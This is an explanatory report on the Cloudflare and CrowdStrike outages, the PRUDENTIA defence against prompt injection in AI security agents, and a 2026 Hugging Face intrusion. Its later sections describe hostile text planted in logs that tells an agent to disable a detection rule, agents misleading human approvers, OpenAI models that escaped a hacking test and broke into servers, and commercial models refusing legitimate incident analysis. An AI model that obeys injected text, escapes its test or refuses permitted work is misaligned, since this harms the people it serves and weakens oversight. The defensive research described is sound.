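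| 14:24 | Staff stop the creation and distribution of new feature files |
| 14:30 | A good file is in place and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Cloudflare detected the failure in three minutes but took about two hours to diagnose it, partly because the symptoms looked like an attack. Engineers were updating the database gradually, and the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part and a good one otherwise. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which Prince calls very unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page coincidentally went down too. It runs on entirely separate infrastructure, so some staff suspected that an attacker was targeting both. Staff also knew of recent large attacks by Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices that floods its targets with traffic.

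Cloudflare's engineers first investigated Workers KV, a storage service that many of the company's other products use, because it was the first to show symptoms. They tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts, but neither could repair a bad file. The company's debugging tools also delayed the pages that were still getting through, because they attached extra information to every error, and with so many errors this used a lot of processing power.

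The bad file kept spreading for nearly three hours after the first errors. Staff knew for the last 47 minutes, from 13:37 to 14:24, that the file was the trigger. They were working on several repairs at once and testing an older version of the file, but they had no quick way to stop the updates. Once they did, most traffic recovered within six minutes.

ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on the monitoring company's own measurements, also puts the first failures at about 11:30. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan it published a month later, puts the outage at about two hours and ten minutes, but in the timeline the main disruption lasted about three hours.

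In hindsight, staff could have ended the outage without understanding its cause by stopping the bot updates at 11:35 and restoring that morning's file. The model would have been slightly outdated. At the time, they had no particular reason to suspect this update over anything else that was changing on the network. But an operator could prepare by building one command that freezes all automatic updates to its defences and restores the versions from a few hours earlier. Responders could then use it before they agree on whether they are under attack.

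### Locked out by the login page

A customer whose website was failing might have wanted to turn off its bot rules or send visitors around Cloudflare. But customers usually make such changes in the Cloudflare dashboard, and most customers could not log in.

The dashboard's login page uses Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots. Turnstile failed along with the proxy, so people who weren't already logged in couldn't get into the dashboard, even though it was mostly working. This was a common-cause failure, since one fault disabled both the defence and the route to its controls.

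The lockout came in two periods. The first ran from 11:30 to 13:10, when staff restored Workers KV by routing it around the proxy. The second ran from 14:40 to 15:30, after the good file was already in place, because a surge of login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard. An emergency route therefore needs enough capacity for everyone to use it in the same few minutes, which is far more than it carries on a normal day.

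Cloudflare's own staff had the same trouble. According to Cloudflare, its security systems kept team members from the tools they needed in both outages, and some internal systems depended on others that were down. Layers of login checks protect these tools, but some of those checks relied on the network that staff were trying to repair.

Customers with an open session, or with a service token (a stored key that lets a program issue commands), could still make changes. Keeping such a token in a safe is a simple way to provide break-glass access, though it has the usual drawback of standing access.

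### The kill switch on 5 December

In early December, security researchers disclosed a serious flaw (CVE-2025-55182) in React Server Components, a part of the popular website-building framework React. Cloudflare wanted to protect customers who hadn't yet fixed their own sites. Its web application firewall, which searches requests for attack code, held only the first 128 kilobytes of a request's content in memory for inspection. Engineers began raising this limit to 1 megabyte, the default limit for requests in Next.js, a common tool for building React sites.

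According to Cloudflare (2025), they made this change through a system that releases changes gradually. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at that moment and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they decided to turn it off using a different system, which sends a setting to every server within seconds.

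Engineers used a kill switch to turn off the tool. The firewall checks each request against a list of rules. Each rule has a filter, which selects some requests, and an action, such as "block" or "log". The "execute" action makes the server run another list of rules and return the results. The test tool used an "execute" rule, so the engineers applied the kill switch to that rule.

The switch made the server skip the second list, as intended. But a later piece of code still expected to find the results. For every "execute" rule, it looked for a data object where it could store them, and the server creates that object only if it runs the rule. Because the server had skipped the rule, the object didn't exist, and the code's attempt to use it made the server return an error instead of the website.

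The setting reached the whole network by 08:48, a minute after engineers released it, and automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and the reversal reached every server a minute later. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who used both the old version of the proxy and a standard set of firewall rules that Cloudflare manages. These customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic (web requests and responses).

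Cloudflare says the error had been in the code for many years. Staff had used the kill switch successfully on a number of occasions, and on 5 December they followed the standard procedure. But nobody had ever used it on an "execute" rule. Its good record came from rules that never ran the faulty code, so it was no evidence about this one. A single trial on an "execute" rule would have exposed the error, because this code failed in the same way every time. (How many trials an operator needs when a stop fails only some of the time is a statistical question, which the stand-down drill takes up.)

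Cloudflare's choice of deployment route made the mistake much more damaging. It rolled out the urgent protection against the React flaw gradually, but removed an idle test tool everywhere in seconds, even though the removal could have waited until the afternoon.

### Should there be more kill switches?

After the November outage, Prince listed "more global kill switches for features" among the planned repairs. Seventeen days later, an existing kill switch caused the next outage. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post by an engineer who doesn't work for the company, still defends such switches, because complex systems will sometimes behave in ways their builders didn't expect and operators benefit from being able to change that behaviour while the system runs. But every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create new ways to fail.

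That seems right, and it suggests treating a kill switch as a part of the product that needs its own tests. Turning off a function puts the system into a state it may never have been in. If a defender has 20 functions that people can switch off separately, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of on and off. Nobody can test all of them, but an operator can test each switch alone and the few combinations it would probably use in an attack.

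Surfing Complexity also warns against concluding from two outages in a month that Cloudflare had become less reliable. If 12 plane crashes happen at random times over a year, the chance that exactly one falls in each month is only about 0.005%. Random events normally cluster, so the two outages are better evidence of particular weaknesses than of a trend.

Some customers stayed online during each outage because Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy, with different code that didn't share every fault. The November file crashed only the new version, and the December switch broke only the old one. Cloudflare will lose this accidental protection once everyone is on the new version, but keeping both would mean maintaining and securing both indefinitely.

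### What Cloudflare repaired

On 5 December, Cloudflare admitted that its planned changes would probably have helped prevent that day's outage, but it hadn't finished them. It has since reported that the work is complete, though nearly all the evidence for the repairs comes from the company itself.

The most important repair was to release configuration changes in stages. Cloudflare already released new software this way, starting with its own employees and then its free customers, and automatically reversed a release if error rates rose. A new system, Snapstone, now applies the same method to configuration changes, including data files like the one in November and control settings like the one in December. Cloudflare says this covers its internal changes "in most cases", so some can presumably still reach the whole network at once.

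Cloudflare also changed how its products handle bad files. If the bot module can't read a new feature file, it should now reject the file and keep using the previous one, or let traffic through if it has no previous one. This would have helped in November but not in December, when the setting was readable and the fault was in the code that acted on it. Only a gradual release or a better test would have caught the kill switch error.

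Cloudflare built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services so that staff can still access them when the normal login system is down. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access, and it gave them few tools. After exercises with small teams, the company held a drill for its whole engineering organisation on 7 April 2026, and more than 200 people took part.

A drill of that size is better evidence than a written procedure because it can reveal expired passwords and missing permissions. But Cloudflare doesn't say how long people took to reach the tools, how many failed to reach them, or whether it disabled the normal login system during the drill. It also doesn't describe anyone playing an attacker and trying to use the emergency routes. With more people holding emergency access, each of the 18 routes also needs its own protection and alarm.

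The company has also written its lessons into engineering rules, and AI systems review all new code against them. One rule forbids the programming shortcut that crashed the proxy in November. If the AI reviewer finds a possible violation, people must review the code as well. This should prevent known mistakes from returning, but it protects less against mistakes that no rule covers yet.

### A test while the repairs were under way

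Cloudflare put some of these ideas to use in another outage, on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic for those addresses. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that a faulty change withdrew about 1,100 of these announcements, a quarter of the total. Nobody could reach the services behind those addresses through Cloudflare. The company again found no attack.

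The change took effect gradually, and engineers reversed it before it reached the other three quarters. The gradual release limited the damage, as Cloudflare had said it would. The dashboard also worked, and some customers used it to restore their own addresses.

Yet the outage lasted six hours and seven minutes, and most of that time went into restoring the addresses that the change had withdrawn. Reversing the change only stopped further withdrawals. For around 300 of the addresses, a software bug had also deleted settings that the servers needed, so customers couldn't fix them through the dashboard and engineers had to do it by hand. Similarly, if an AI defender wrongly suspended 1,100 accounts, its owner could stop it in a minute and still need a working day to put the accounts right, unless the defender had recorded the earlier state of each one.

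Customers' access to their controls remains a weak point. outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026), a copy of a status notice, records a partial dashboard outage on 26 November 2026 that left the network's security features working. In such an outage, the defences continue to act while some customers can't adjust them. The backup routes for Cloudflare's engineers don't by themselves restore those customers' access.

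### Open, closed or stale

In November, the new proxy effectively failed closed, because an error in one security module blocked all the traffic that depended on that module. Cloudflare now says the proxy should have let the traffic pass. This is sensible for a bot score, but letting traffic pass also reduces security, and how much depends on why the module failed.

Suppose an online shop loses 10 units for each hour offline, and 50 units if bots attack during an hour without protection. Let p be the chance that they attack in that hour.

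expected loss from failing open = p × 50

loss from failing closed = 10

The shop should fail open if p is below 20%. If a random software fault disables the bot module, p might be 5%, so the expected loss from failing open is 2.5 units, compared with 10 from going offline. But if an attacker crashed the module, they probably did so to get in. With p near 100%, the expected loss from failing open is about 50 units, and the shop would do better to go offline for an hour.

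So the right choice depends on whether the failure is an accident or an attack, and in November Cloudflare's staff couldn't tell which for about two hours. A program that has to choose within milliseconds will usually have even less information. An operator therefore has to decide beforehand for each service, based on what an intruder could do there. Letting unscored visitors read a news site does little harm. A hospital's password-checking service should block logins when it can't verify them, and the hospital then needs another way for doctors to reach patients' records.

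Failing stale avoids much of this dilemma because both the traffic and the protection continue:

| On a bad feature file | Effect on visitors | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | They see an error page | An outage, by causing the error |
| Fail open | They get through without a bot score | Entry without screening, by causing the error |
| Fail stale | They get through with a score from the older file | Time to use tactics that the older file doesn't cover |

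An attacker could exploit the stale option by quietly making every new file unreadable. Websites would work as usual while their protection became outdated, perhaps for weeks. A system that fails stale therefore needs an alarm for the age of its configuration, and a limit after which a person has to decide what to do. It also needs an older configuration that works, which a newly started server may not have. In that case, Cloudflare chooses for each product whether to fail open or closed.

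### The price of waiting

Cloudflare can send a setting to 90% of its servers within seconds, an ability it built to respond quickly to new attacks. If criminals start using a new flaw in the morning, a defence that arrives in the evening misses much of the attack. Releasing settings gradually gives up some of that speed.

Suppose a company sends each update to 1% of its servers, then to 10%, 50% and 100%, with ten minutes between stages. (Cloudflare's real stages vary by service.) The average server gets the update after about 24 minutes:

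0.09 × 10 + 0.40 × 20 + 0.50 × 30 = 23.9 minutes

In return, the company can catch a faulty update while it affects few people. The December alerts came within three minutes, so a staged release would have stopped at the first stage. It would have affected about 0.28% of traffic rather than 28%, if customers were spread evenly across the servers.

For most updates, a 24-minute delay is worth accepting for such a large reduction in damage. The delay is a bigger problem for a feature file that changes every five minutes, because most servers would be several versions behind. It does the most harm when attackers are already using a flaw everywhere. An operator might then shorten the stages to a minute or two. That would still have been enough to catch the November crash in many cases, since a server that can't load its file fails at once.

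Stop commands need separate treatment, because an owner whose defender starts isolating healthy machines can't wait half an hour for the order to reach every server. Returning to a recent configuration is usually the safest change to send quickly, since the servers have already run it with real traffic. A kill switch may put them in a state they have never been in. The owner could first apply it to a few servers and watch them for about a minute, but skip that step if the defender is doing serious harm. On 5 December, Cloudflare was only turning off a test tool that was too old for the job and was doing no such harm.

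### CrowdStrike: the correction that couldn't arrive

Cloudflare could still reach its own servers, whereas CrowdStrike, a security company, lost contact with many of its customers' machines on 19 July 2024 after a faulty update to its Falcon product. The update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate in OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026).

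Falcon uses AI models on each machine to detect attacks, but the faulty update belonged to a separate set of behavioural rules. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company wrote the update to catch newly observed methods that attackers use to control hijacked machines. CrowdStrike was trying to keep up with attackers, as Cloudflare was in both of its outages.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a new type of rule, which had 21 fields, and the software on customers' machines, which supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed the mismatch for months because every earlier rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read a 21st value. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value there, and the software read past the end of its list into invalid memory and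 crashed. Windows crashed too, because the software ran in the kernel, the core of Windows that controls the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's program for checking updates had approved the rule because it also assumed that there would be 21 values. The company did not release this kind of update in stages. It was confident because four earlier ones had worked, but those had never run the faulty code. Cloudflare had trusted its kill switch for a similar reason.

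CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected machines that hadn't yet received it. But many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) told customers to restart these machines, preferably on a wired network because it connects faster, and to repair them by hand if that didn't work. Machines with encrypted disks could require a recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update, about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

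### Recovery on the machine, and security outside the kernel

CrowdStrike has since added the missing checks and now releases such updates in stages. Customers can delay updates for important machines or keep them on a chosen version, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025). A hospital could therefore update its office computers a day before its intensive care unit, but the unit would go without protection against new attacks for that day.

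Automatic recovery on the machine itself is the change that best fits the failure of July 2024. The software now detects repeated crashes and switches the machine to a safe mode without human help. This doesn't require a correction to arrive over the network, so it could work in the situation where CrowdStrike's withdrawal of the update failed. The company's account includes no results from a real outage of this kind.

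Microsoft worked on the same problem in Windows. Microsoft (2024) announced a tool for repairing machines remotely after widespread failures, and said that security companies in its partner programme must release all updates gradually and monitor them. It also began building a way for security products to run outside the kernel. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft promised selected partners a private preview of this platform the following month. OKdiario reports that the company made it generally available on 17 November 2026.

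Under this arrangement, the security product runs like an ordinary application and Windows carries out the most sensitive operations for it. If the product crashes, Windows should keep running. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that a security process can still freeze, slow the machine down or apply the wrong rules. Moving the product out of the kernel would have made the CrowdStrike crash much less severe, but it wouldn't stop a defender from blocking the wrong people.

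Running a security product outside the kernel may also make it easier to attack. Jeff Tang, a Windows security consultant, told the news site Cybersecurity Dive in an article on Channel Dive that such a product is on the same level as the malware it is trying to stop, so each has the same opportunity to shut down the other. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in the design of Windows, added that the product may detect a harmful program too late if the program runs only briefly. Both spoke before Microsoft released the finished platform, which may reduce these risks. But tamper protection exists because of the same concern. Running in the kernel makes a defender hard for an intruder to switch off, but also makes it hard for the owner to recover from the defender's mistakes.

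In July 2025, CrowdStrike still considered kernel access critical but said it would adopt Microsoft's alternatives where they protect customers equally well. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET expects a mixture, with some products or parts of products staying in the kernel. A bad update to those can still crash the whole machine, and its owner will depend on staged releases and on recovery tools that work without a network connection.

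## PRUDENTIA: stopping hostile text from directing an AI agent

If a large language model runs an AI defender, an attacker may be able to misdirect it without a stolen password, by placing a sentence where the model will read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes PRUDENTIA, an agent design from Microsoft, EPFL and TU Wien. PRUDENTIA limits what the agent can do after reading hostile text, and doesn't depend on the model recognising that the text is hostile.

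### Evidence that the attacker writes

A security log records what visitors do, and visitors choose much of its wording. Someone who requests a web page chooses the address and can change the name their browser gives, and someone who fails to log in has chosen the username. The log should record all this exactly, because investigators need it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a design for investigating intrusions in cloud services, therefore treats logs as partly written by the adversary. Emails and uploaded files expose a defender to an adversary's text in the same way.

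An ordinary program stores a username as a string of characters, but a language model receives the username, the rest of the log and its operator's instructions as one stretch of text, and can mistake one for another. Prompt injection therefore takes little effort. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that the web request that carries an attack can also carry an instruction to ignore it.

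The tests used artificial logs and gpt-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. The model had to label events, summarise them or recommend a response. These three tasks, combined with four kinds of injected text and four levels of protection, made 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious entries. A blunt command to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled harmless, but a false claim to speak for the security staff did so for 68% of attacks when the model had no special protection. The model did worse at summaries, leaving out or playing down the attack in 96% of cases when the injected text imitated the log's own formatting.

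The strongest defence, which restricted the model to fixed forms of answer, reduced the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. But false claims of authority still worked on 33% of the labelling tasks under that defence, compared with 15% when the prompt only marked log fields as untrusted.

Nakajima (2026), in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, got a better result from strict output formats in 800 trials with four models investigating a compromised Windows machine. When the analyst demanded a strict format, hidden text made one model report no threat in 12% of trials and the other three in none. With looser requests, it made one model report no threat at least 98% of the time. The two studies used different models and different hostile texts, so a strict format seems worth having but unsafe to rely on.

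Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, used a larger set of 12,847 log entries and three models. Attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and a combination of input filters, firmer prompts and output checks left 8.4%. That is still a lot if the attacker can keep trying. If each entry had an independent 8.4% chance, 30 entries would give a 93% chance that at least one worked:

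1 − 0.916³⁰ ≈ 0.93

These three studies measured what a model reports, whereas *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured which commands it issues. *LogJack* gave eight models tools for running commands on a cloud platform and intercepted the commands before they ran. Each model was tested five times on each of 32 hostile texts, which were placed in cloud logs and similar records. Llama 3.3 70B issued the attacker's exact command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Sonnet's results also show that noticing an attack is different from resisting it, since it flagged the hostile text in 71.9% of trials, yet in 19.4% it issued some other dangerous command that it had come up with itself.

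Shah also tested commercial filters meant to detect injected text. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts when they were presented without the log formatting.

### Labels that travel with the data

All these defences make a successful injection less likely. PRUDENTIA uses information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that tracks where data came from and restricts what a program may do with it.

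The system first labels each piece of data as it arrives. A trust label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label lists the people who may read it. For example, the operator's request is trusted, while a username that a stranger typed is untrusted.

Anything the system derives from data then takes on the restrictions of all its inputs. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may read an incident report, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a customer list. If the agent summarises both, and strangers wrote part of the report, the summary gets these labels:

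trust = trusted + untrusted = untrusted

readers = {Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}

The agent's context, meaning all the text the model is currently working from, has labels too. Once the model has read something untrusted, every action it proposes counts as untrusted.

Finally, a program compares the labels with a rule before each action. Kolluri and colleagues use two rules. An action with consequences, such as changing a setting, needs a trusted context and trusted inputs. An action that sends data out can also pass if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. Actions without consequences, such as a search, always pass. An action that fails the check can go ahead only if a person approves it.

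The program never interprets the text, so no wording can influence it. This guarantee holds only if the labels and rules are correct and the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. It therefore gives no protection against an attacker who has taken over the operator's account.

Applied crudely, these rules would soon leave an agent unable to act, because one hostile log field would make its whole context untrusted. FIDES, the earlier system on which PRUDENTIA builds, avoids this by hiding untrusted text behind placeholders. The planning model receives only each placeholder's name. It can pass the placeholder to a tool, or have a second, isolated model answer a question about the hidden text. It can also open the placeholder to read the text itself, but its context then becomes untrusted.

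### Planning before reading

FIDES doesn't give its planner the rules, so the planner may open a placeholder by default, with no warning that its next action will need approval. PRUDENTIA gives its planner the rule for every tool and the current label of its context. Before opening a placeholder, the planner is supposed to explain why it needs the text and list the actions it plans to take next. It might then leave the text hidden and query the isolated model instead.

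Kolluri and colleagues added this through prompts, examples and a planning tool, without changing the underlying check. A bad plan therefore leads to extra approvals or an unfinished task, but it doesn't let a forbidden action through.

The planner can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data, which relabels it as trusted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, highlights this separation between permission to trust data and approval to act. For example, if a harmless email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential action, a person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions individually.

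For an AI defender, endorsement might suit a list of hostile addresses from a partner organisation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that proof of origin, such as a digital signature, could justify looser labels for such material. Endorsing a log field that a stranger filled in would be a serious mistake, because actions based on it would no longer need approval.

PRUDENTIA has no similar shortcut for secrecy. Whether someone may release private data depends too much on the situation, so a person has to approve each release.

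### Disabling a detection rule

Suppose a cloud provider's detection rule 114 raises an alert when someone creates an access key from an unfamiliar country. The rule has raised 300 alerts overnight, and an analyst asks the defender to find out why. An attacker has written in the browser name field of a web request that rule 114 is faulty and that staff have agreed to turn it off.

| Step | Trust label of the agent's context |
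|---|---|
| The analyst asks about rule 114 | Trusted |
| The agent fetches the log, with visitors' text behind placeholders | Trusted |
| The agent opens the browser name without asking for endorsement | Untrusted |
| The agent proposes turning off rule 114 | Untrusted, so the check blocks the action |

The rule stays on even if the model treats the claim as true, because turning off a rule is a consequential action and the context is untrusted. This decision depends only on the trust label. The secrecy label would matter if the agent tried to email the log to someone outside the security team.

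The system now asks a person. Kolluri and colleagues left the design of this request to future work, but they recommend showing the labels and the origin of the data. On those lines, the approver might see this:

| Item | What the approver sees |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Turn off detection rule 114 for all accounts |
| Reason for asking | The agent read untrusted text before proposing this |
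| Origin of that text | Browser name in a web request from an unknown address, 02:14 |
| Agent's argument (unverified) | The rule is faulty and staff have agreed to turn it off |
| Effect | No more alerts about new keys from unfamiliar countries |

An approver who reads the third line should refuse, because staff don't announce their decisions in a stranger's browser name.

The same check would block a correct decision. If the defender read the hidden parts of the log and rightly concluded that a thief was using an engineer's account, it would still need approval to suspend the account. An office assistant can do many jobs without reading strangers' text, but much of what a defender knows comes from data an attacker can influence. Under strict rules, an unattended defender would often have to stop and wait for approval.

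An operator could loosen the rules so that untrusted evidence can trigger a short containment of an ordinary laptop but never the removal of a protection. An attacker could then provoke containments, but couldn't trick the defender into switching off a protection.

### How often the agent needs a person

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests undervalued this kind of security because they counted only the tasks an agent finished. They add two measures of its dependence on people:

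HITL load = number of actions that fail the check, added up over all completed tasks

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k such actions ÷ all tasks

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, fails one, and completes the other three with 0, 1 and 4 actions that need approval. Its HITL load is 5. TCR@0, the share of tasks it completes without any approvals, is 25%. TCR@1 is 50%, and the rate with unlimited approvals is 75%.

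The main experiment used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in banking, messaging, travel and general office work. The basic agent in the comparison needs approval for every consequential action. A second agent adds labels and checks, and FIDES adds placeholders as well. With GPT-5 as the model, the averages over repeated runs were:

| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with none | Approvals needed (HITL load) |
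|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA needed less than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES. With o4-mini, an older and smaller reasoning model, PRUDENTIA still needed fewer approvals (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks. With GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, PRUDENTIA did worse than FIDES, needing 23.8 approvals against 7.8 and completing 42.5% of tasks alone against 50.3%. Planning around the rules evidently requires a model that plans well, so the benefit may grow as models improve.

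The approval counts are probably too low for real work. No people took part; the researchers counted the actions that failed the check and assumed that someone would approve them. They also left out failed tasks, in most of which the agent kept attempting blocked actions, because they reasoned that a person would soon notice and stop it. That is fair, but the person would still have received the first few requests.

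PRUDENTIA is also slower. With o4-mini, it averaged 7.9 turns per banking task, compared with 2.6 for the basic agent with labels. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't yet tried to reduce this overhead. Shahriar and colleagues found that stronger protection consistently required more time and computation in the defences they surveyed. A few extra turns could matter during a ransomware attack, even though they hardly matter when an agent is paying a bill.

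The second experiment, WASP, tested agents that use a web browser. Each agent had to post a comment or upvote a post on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, where other users' posts contained hostile instructions. There were 84 cases for each of four models. The instructions diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 29.2% of GitLab cases and 36.1% to 61.1% of Reddit cases, depending on the model. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model on both sites.

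The result is clean, but the problem was easy because an agent can upvote a post without reading it, so PRUDENTIA could leave all the hostile text hidden. A defender has to examine such text, which makes the AgentDojo tasks that depend on untrusted data a closer comparison. PRUDENTIA still reduced approvals on those tasks by a factor of up to 2.5. Kolluri and colleagues took the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to be zero by design instead of measuring it in the same way, because they assumed that a person would stop any harmful action that reached the approval stage.

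Neither benchmark resembles a security operations centre, where agents may share data and keep it for weeks. Labels only accumulate restrictions, so more and more of the system's data is marked untrusted or secret, which is called label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied label creep in a simulator. The loss of usefulness correlated with features of how the agents and tools were connected, with a correlation of up to 0.96. An operator could limit label creep by starting each investigation with a fresh context, but the agent would then lose whatever it had learned from the previous one.

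### False evidence that gives no orders

A planted instruction tells the defender what to do, whereas false evidence only misleads it about what is happening.

For example, an attacker could make 500 failed login attempts under an engineer's name. The log would be accurate and contain no instruction for a filter to find. The logging system counts the failures, so an operator might reasonably label the count as trusted. The check would then allow the defender to suspend an innocent engineer. A trust label describes where data came from, but accurate data from a reliable source can still support a false conclusion.

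*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that lies between the two, aimed at agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. The researchers sent faulty requests to an application so that it would log errors containing text of their choice. The text gave a plausible but false explanation of the fault and a repair that would weaken the system. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 log records containing such text. In a demonstration on that network, an agent running on GPT-4o accepted the explanation and recommended installing software from a source the attacker had chosen. Agents usually flagged conventional injected commands as suspicious, but this text looked like help with their job.

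Pasquini and colleagues propose removing user-supplied text from the records before the agent reads them, and report that this blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at repairs. A security team would find it harder to give up that text, because the hostile part of a web request is often the evidence an analyst is looking for.

PRUDENTIA would require approval before an agent that had read such a record could install anything. But it checks actions, not answers to the user. In an example run from Kolluri and colleagues, the agent opens an email, finds a password-reset link and passes it on to the user without any approval. The user had asked for the link, but an attacker's email could have supplied an attacker's link. Similarly, if hostile text leads the agent to report that it found no threat, the report needs no approval because it isn't a consequential action, and the analyst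 may close the case.

### Deceiving the approver

When the check sends a decision to a person, the agent's explanation may repeat the attacker's false diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often added true details to it. In their demonstration, the attacker hadn't supplied the exact version of the server software, but the agent looked it up and included it in the explanation, which made the harmful repair look better researched than it was.

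*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from the same year finding that people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them. It adds that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, "Turn off rule 114" looks like routine maintenance unless the approver knows that somebody created a suspicious key an hour ago.

Kolluri and colleagues expect that fewer approval requests will reduce confirmation fatigue, where people approve requests by reflex because they see so many. This is plausible, but their experiments couldn't test it because they had no human approvers. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that little research has examined human approval of agents' actions.

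An approver needs at least one source of information that the attacker can't write to and the agent hasn't summarised. For rule 114, this could be the provider's record of approved changes, or a phone call to the colleague who supposedly agreed. Checking takes a few minutes, and the rule stays on in the meantime. Waiting is riskier when the agent proposes suspending a stolen account, so the operator also has to decide what the agent does if no approver responds.

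## Hugging Face in July 2026: a defender blocked by its model suppliers

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers behind it. The company's security staff used language models to detect the intrusion and to investigate what the agents had done, but the commercial models they first chose for the investigation refused much of the work. The suppliers' safeguards blocked requests the staff had every right to make, even though nobody had stolen an administrator's password or planted a false instruction.

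### The intrusion

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the machines that process uploads. The attacker then took credentials and spread into several internal clusters (groups of servers that work together) over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or software packages. In a later timeline, excerpted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company reported that the only customer content the attacker accessed was five datasets of solutions to security tests.

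Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the source was its own models, which had escaped from an internal test of hacking skill and were looking for the test's answers. (The stand-down drill takes up what this behaviour implies for testing.) According to OpenAI's technical report, it had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the break-in affected its data. So OpenAI, the only company that could have switched the agents off, didn't know during the attack that they were attacking anyone.

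### Detection, analysis and repair

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Press reports by Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) credit it with detecting the attack, but in its own account Hugging Face describes using the model only for the analysis.

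| Job | What AI did | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A language model sorted security alerts, and the system linked related ones | Responded to the result |
| Analysis | Agents rebuilt the timeline, decoded the attacker's files and listed the credentials it had touched | Directed the investigation and changed models when the first ones refused |
| Repair | No reported role | Cut off network access, closed the flaws, replaced credentials and rebuilt machines |

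The analysis agents processed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, which is plausible. The later timeline counts about 17,600 actions. At one minute each, one person would need 293 hours to read them all once. A team of ten would need nearly four working days, and most of what they read would be failed attempts.

The agents also had to decode much of the material, because the attacker had encrypted it. A simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the leaked secrets, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Reproducing the attacker's encoding, with GLM-5.2's help, turned up four times as many. A company that replaced only the credentials from the first scan would have left three out of four still working. (Hugging Face also began a wider replacement as a precaution.)

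OpenAI provided a partial outside check on this work. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on another company's service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

Staff closed the routes by which datasets could run code, removed the attacker from the clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, reports that they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies because they couldn't tell scattered test code from rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rebuilding everything in doubt meant that staff didn't have to rely on a model to assess each file.

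The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee helped write, lists replaced credentials, rebuilt infrastructure and AI-assisted reconstruction as the response that worked. Only the reconstruction depended on a language model. In its first announcement, OpenAI credited Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with stopping the activity. But Hugging Face doesn't attribute any repair to an agent, and noze reports that the security team cut the network access.

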